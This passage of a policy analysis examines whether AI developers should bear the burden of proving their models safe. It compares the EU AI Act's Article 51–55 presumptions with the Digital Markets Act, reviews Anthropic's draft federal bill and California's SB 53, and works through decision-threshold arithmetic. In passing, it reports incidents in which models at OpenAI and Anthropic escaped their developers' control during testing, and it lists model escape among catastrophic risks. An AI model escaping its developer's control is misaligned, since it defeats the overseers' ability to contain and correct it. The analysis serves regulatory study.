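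The idea of placing a burden on AI developers seems to have come mainly from the regulation of finance and dangerous products. None of these proposals appears to use the 2019 report or the Digital Markets Act as its model for AI safety.

### When shifting the burden can work

Singh and colleagues use a formal model to examine when a regulator can keep non-compliant providers out of a market without driving out compliant ones. In the model, a provider knows how its system behaves, but the regulator sees only a sample of results. The provider pays an entry fee, *C*, and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap, *R*.

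No licence on the menu may give a non-compliant provider an expected revenue above *C*, but at least one must do so for each compliant provider. Providers that know they fall short then have no reason to enter, so the regulator does not have to prove that any particular system is bad.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant result distributions is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of two non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. The reason is short. Suppose systems P and Q are both non-compliant, and a provider uses P for a share λ of requests and Q for the rest. Under any licence π, its expected revenue is

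λ E_P[π] + (1 − λ) E_Q[π] ≤ *C*,

because neither expectation exceeds *C*. If the rule treats the mixture as compliant, the regulator has to offer it a licence worth more than *C*, and no such licence can exist.

Mixing models creates a problem for safety checklists. Suppose a rule requires an average score above 70% on each of two tests. One model scores 100% and 60%, another scores 60% and 100%, and both fail. A service that sends each request to one of the two at random averages 80% on both tests and passes, although neither model has improved. The regulator can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but that excludes some providers that meet the original rule. It can also replace the separate minimums with one weighted score, but that changes what the rule protects.

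The link with the burden of proof is clearest when the licence depends on a statistical test. The test assumes that the provider is non-compliant unless its results show otherwise, which puts the burden on the provider. The highest permitted chance of passing a non-compliant provider works as the standard of proof. It equals *C*/*R*, the fee divided by the cap, so a fee of 5 and a cap of 100 allow a 5% chance.

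In one experiment, the regulator wanted to exclude image classifiers that recognised birds partly from the background. The sounder model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the model that relied on backgrounds could not recover its entry fee of 15. The approach suits failures like this one, which show up in a reasonable number of samples, but it is less useful against catastrophes. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will enter anyway, and a sample of ordinary requests may not reveal a rare but disastrous failure.

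### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's system for classifying models is the closest legal parallel to the Digital Markets Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model is then classified as posing systemic risk, which places extra duties on its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider can contest the classification under Article 52.

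The AI Act's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, lets a provider "present, with its notification, sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," its model does not belong in the class. Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act contains the same words. Under both laws, a company loses if it "was not able to demonstrate" its case. The drafters of the AI Act almost certainly borrowed from the earlier law, although the wording does not show why. They drew less on the 2019 advisers, who had left it to the authority to prove that a platform was dominant.

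| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the presumption | Turnover or market value, together with user numbers | More than 10²⁵ training operations |
| Time to notify the Commission | Two months | Two weeks |
| What the company must show to escape | The service does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | The model's specific characteristics mean that it does not present systemic risks |
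| Further stage for strong arguments | The Commission can open a market investigation | None in Article 52 |

Article 52 requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated its case. Because of the missing stage, the article does not specify what happens to arguments that are well substantiated but inconclusive. The word "demonstrate" suggests that the provider loses, but a provider could argue that the Commission may reject its arguments only when both conditions hold.

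The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission itself must then justify the designation, much as it did for iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The presumption concerns the model's status, not its safety. A provider that fails to rebut it can still sell the model, and the failure does not mean the Commission has found the model unsafe. A provider that succeeds has shown only that the model lacks risks of the kind and scale that the Act calls systemic. That test is still closer to a question about safety than anything in Article 3(5), under which a platform can escape designation without discussing whether its conduct does harm.

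Article 55 deals with safety more directly by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks. The Commission told Soares that such obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Deloitte points out in *The GPAI Code of Practice*. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance with the duties it covers. A provider that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance".

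This places some of the burden on developers, but they have to show that they are meeting their duties, not that the model is safe. A company could assess the risks carefully, take adequate precautions and still release a model that causes serious harm.

### Who would have to prove what

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may lead to the first cases. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc recounts a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

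*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to set out preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response with evidence before it could fine either company. The regulation also refers to the Commission's use of "information necessary to prove an infringement". The Commission therefore seems to bear the burden of proof, as it does when it fines a gatekeeper.

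The Commission would have to show, for instance, that a company had assessed the risk of an escape poorly or had failed to report a serious incident. It would not have to prove that the models are dangerous. The escapes are evidence of poor risk management, but a company could reply that its precautions were adequate and failed anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice, so they should not ordinarily need to show that they comply by other means. The dispute would probably be over whether they kept the code's commitments, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents.

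The companies could also argue that the AI Act does not apply. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Gori told Soares that experts disagree over how the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. Reversing the burden of proof would not help much here, because it resolves doubts about facts, and this dispute is mainly about what the law means.

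The Commission has other ways to overcome a developer's advantage in knowledge. It can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numerical values learned in training) and anything else the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence is sufficient at first sight. Relying on a prima facie finding lowers the standard of proof without shifting the burden, which is closer to what the arithmetic in the 2019 report supports.

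These powers weaken the claim that only a reversed burden can protect the public, provided the AI Office has enough staff to use them. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

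## The case against the comparison and the points in dispute

The main critics of early intervention in AI markets write about competition and say little about safety. Their objections still matter, because doubts about the platform rules also apply to using those rules as a precedent for AI.

### Objections to presuming harm in a young market

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the fullest case. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of early antitrust action, presents his argument in *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*. The argument is that regulators presume certain practices of large technology companies are anti-competitive and make the companies prove otherwise, before anyone has enough evidence to judge the effects. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the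 Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares this to the film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The article lists no funder.

Barnett's main example is Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which American, British and EU regulators examined. Regulators open such inquiries because they fear that a platform will extend its existing power into AI models. Barnett answers that OpenAI may have needed more money than venture investors would risk, and that its contracts left it free to deal with Microsoft's rivals. OpenAI licensed its chatbot to Apple in 2024 and signed an $11.9 billion cloud-computing deal with CoreWeave in 2025. Barnett argues that if regulators had obstructed such partnerships, only the big platforms could have afforded to develop these models.

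This is good evidence against presuming harm whenever a platform funds an AI start-up. It is weaker evidence against the 2019 proposal, whose requirement of high and lasting barriers to entry would probably have excluded a market in which a start-up could overtake Google. Barnett also wants critics of the partnership to show how OpenAI could have entered as quickly without it, but an authority could rarely prove what would have happened otherwise.

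Barnett, one of the few writers on AI to cite the 2019 report directly, cites it as an example of the thinking to avoid. The citations concern acquisitions and market power, so they do not show that the report influenced proposals on AI safety.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the draft Digital Markets Act as "precautionary antitrust" in *The Digital Markets Act* (2021). It argued that size thresholds discourage smaller companies from growing and that compliance costs protect incumbents. ITIF also said that the 2019 report led to the Act, but the evidence does not show this.

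Both of ITIF's arguments apply to AI. A developer could keep a training run just below 10²⁵ operations to avoid the EU's extra duties, although supporters of those duties may not mind if companies hesitate before building more capable models. The cost of compliance is a more serious problem. If only the richest companies can afford to prove that their models are safe, a safety rule could create the entrenched positions that the 2019 advisers wanted to prevent.

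Pryor (2025), in *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?*, argues that interventions in digital markets have often rested on faulty economics, and that repeating the mistake could undermine the safe development of frontier AI. For example, developers who fear antitrust cases could avoid cooperating on safety, such as by refusing to agree to delay a risky release. This is a reason to apply competition law to AI companies carefully, but it is a weak argument against a duty to prove safety, which might even encourage them to share methods.

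Supporters of early action reply that waiting also does harm. AI Now Institute's *Aggressively weaponizing scaled assets to lock in absolute advantage* quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "doing nothing is also a policy choice". She is right, but that doesn't show which choice does less harm.

### Leaving the burden with the government

A government can demand more of AI developers without making them prove that their models are safe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Developers therefore bear a burden of production, which means they must supply evidence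 but can release a model even if that evidence leaves doubt about its safety.

Singer and colleagues present the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench bad rules, but acting too late may expose society to serious harm, so the state first collects evidence to base later rules on. They also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. The report discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

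Anthropic has proposed a federal system under which the government could block a model but would still bear the burden of proof. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

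TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. No other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would examine the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the department would still need to make its own detailed case, separate from what any evaluator had said.

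| Approach | What the developer must do | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Disclose its risk management and the evidence for it | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Undergo independent evaluation | The developer can release the model |
| Reversed burden of proof | Persuade the regulator that the model is safe enough | The developer cannot release the model |

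Under the draft, the judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. It therefore omits the harm of wrongly allowing, which is part of the 2019 formula. The judge would only see cases in which the department alleges a very large harm, however, which makes the omission less important.

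Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put some of the company's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out others the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and finds it inadequate. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on which state laws the bill would override, but that would not change who bears the burden of proof.

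### Market power and capability

The 2019 proposal applies to entrenched companies, while most AI proposals apply to dangerous models. This difference would matter less if AI developers were also becoming entrenched.

The evidence on whether AI markets are becoming entrenched is mixed. In 2023 the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek found that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, largely because training is expensive and serving another user is cheap. These economies of scale remained but had not yet produced a monopoly by November 2024, when Vipra and Korinek reported fierce competition, with 16 laboratories having produced models better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

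Newer market-share figures can support either side. Barnett reports that in December 2025 OpenAI had 75% of the US chatbot market, ahead of Microsoft's Copilot with 9.4%, Perplexity with 7.4% and Google's Gemini with almost 6%. Barnett argues this shows an independent developer beating the platforms. But under EU competition law, a 75% share held for long enough would ordinarily indicate dominance. The figure also covers only US chatbots, and ICLE considers Anthropic ahead in services for businesses.

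Data may be less of an obstacle to newcomers than the 2019 advisers thought. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that engineers have found ways to train models with less data, and that access to the right data matters more than having a lot of user data. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* expresses more concern that companies will extend their power from one layer of the industry to another. Barnett's own survey finds fewer competitors in chips and cloud computing than in applications. The companies with the most durable market power may therefore be the developers' suppliers, who would not, as suppliers, have to prove that models are safe.

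On this evidence, it would be hard to use market power to justify reversing the burden of proof for AI developers in general. Supporters can reply that a model can be dangerous whatever its developer's market share.

That reply is convincing, but supporters who make it give up the 2019 advisers' main reason for reversing the burden, which was that new competitors would not correct a mistake. They need another reason to think mistakes will last. They have one for the worst harms, since no later competitor or court ruling can undo a pandemic. The argument is much weaker for harms a developer can fix with an update.

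A capability trigger can also go out of date. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that better algorithms, or training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, may produce models that deserve attention but fall below a computing threshold. Other models may stay above it long after experience has shown them to be harmless. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* makes a similar criticism of the Digital Markets Act, which legislators wrote with large platforms in mind. Letting companies rebut a presumption corrects only the error of covering harmless models, because a company below the threshold has no reason to volunteer for regulation.

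### The formula with a larger harm

Suppose that wrongly allowing an AI model costs 100 times as much as wrongly forbidding it, instead of twice as much as in the 2019 report's example. This ratio is invented, but it shows how the formula behaves. The threshold for prohibition becomes

1 / (1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 1%.

Suppose that allowing a harmful model is 100 times as bad as forbidding a harmless one. If a regulator thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing harm, forbidding it has an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and allowing it has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2. The regulator should forbid the model even though it is 98% likely to be harmless. Under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard, a regulator with the burden of proof would have to allow a model with a 49% chance of causing a disaster. This is a strong argument for caution wherever the two losses really are that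 unequal.

But the result depends heavily on the ratio.

| Cost of wrongly allowing, if wrongly forbidding costs 1 | Threshold for prohibition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the true ratio is 10 and a regulator guesses 100, it will forbid every model whose probability of harm is between 1% and 9%, although society would be better off with those models. If it also makes developers prove that their models are below the threshold, it may forbid many safer ones too, because few developers could show that a new general-purpose model has less than a 1% chance of ever contributing to serious harm. An official can also lower the threshold by imagining a worse disaster, without learning anything about the model.

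Nobody has a reliable way to measure the ratio. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, a study published by the UK government, estimated that prohibitions would reduce the value of the AI market much more than other rules would, but it could not quantify the harm that prohibitions would prevent. The two sides of the debate can therefore treat that benefit as negligible or enormous. *Synthetic futures and competition law* adds that autonomous systems may create threats that standard economics does not predict, in which case the probability of harm is also a guess.

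When a model is wrongly prohibited, its developer loses sales, people lose whatever the model would have done for them, and other developers may become more cautious. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two critics of government intervention, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who expect unexplained orders to make companies "slow-walk new models".

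The case for a low threshold also depends on how long a prohibition lasts. In June 2026 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp, before any final finding that excluding them harmed competition. ICLE's *Act First, Learn Later* objects that measures like this "front-load the costs of being wrong". A temporary hold on an AI model would have the same drawback, but it would delay the model rather than ban it permanently. A developer can still release a model after a delay, but nobody can recall one once people have downloaded copies. The case for a low threshold is therefore stronger when the regulator wants a few months for testing than when it wants a permanent ban. Even short delays could become a heavy burden, though, if every new model faced one.

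### Whether a developer could make the showing

A platform that raises an efficiency defence has to demonstrate that a known practice has a particular benefit. It can show a new ranking to half its users and measure whether they find products faster. Proving that the benefit outweighs the harm to competition is harder, but the evidence still concerns observable effects.

An AI developer would have to show that something very rare will not happen. Users will use the model in ways the developer did not foresee, and some will try to defeat its safeguards. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warn that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model can pass every test on a list and still have a dangerous capability that nobody thought to test for.

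The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*N*.

The probability of at least one failure is about 1% after 1,000 attempts, but more than 99.99% after a million. A developer could therefore prove that its safeguards almost never fail on any single attempt and still far exceed a 1% threshold for the model as a whole. It would also need evidence about who will have access to the model, for how long, and how quickly the developer can stop a persistent attacker.

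The best reply is that a regulator can ask a narrower question. Companies have often rebutted the Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper presumption by showing something specific about how businesses use a service. An AI developer might similarly show that its model gives a would-be bioterrorist no more help than existing tools do. That is far more manageable than proving general safety, but if the model does give more help, the developer would have to rely on its safeguards, which brings back the problem of repeated attempts.

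The government faces the same difficulty when it bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to show that a risk was foreseeable and imminent, perhaps before anyone outside the company had used the model. An attacker might need months to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon, so a judge could reasonably doubt that the danger was imminent. If neither side can prove much, developers will release most models when the government bears the burden and few when they bear it themselves.

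### Who judges the evidence

Under a reversed burden, a regulator does not have to find the danger itself, but it still has to tell a sound safety case from a persuasive bad one. If it lacks the staff to do this, it may approve whatever it receives or leave applications waiting. More funding would help, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year.

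Governments can also rely on outside evaluators, but then they need a way to judge them. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, partly because it would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

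*Regulatory Markets*, which has a 2026 version, proposes that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. A private regulator would have to show that it achieves outcomes chosen by the government, so it would also bear a burden of proof. That requirement might prevent the race to the bottom that Bullock fears in areas such as hiring, where the government can measure discrimination. It offers less protection against rare disasters, because a private regulator could have a perfect record until the first disaster happens.

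Anthropic's draft gives the final decision to a judge, who would not defer to the department or the evaluators on any question. A judge may know little about biology or cybersecurity, but a court can restrain officials who act for reasons other than safety. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to require US approval before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). The Cato Institute quotes Anthropic's response that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process "grounded in technical facts".

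That episode shows a danger in reversing the burden of proof. An official who wanted to stop a model for political reasons could do so without proving anything, simply by finding the developer's evidence unpersuasive. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would limit this power. A deadline like the one for gatekeeper designations would also help, but legislators would have to decide whether a model may go on sale if the regulator misses the deadline.
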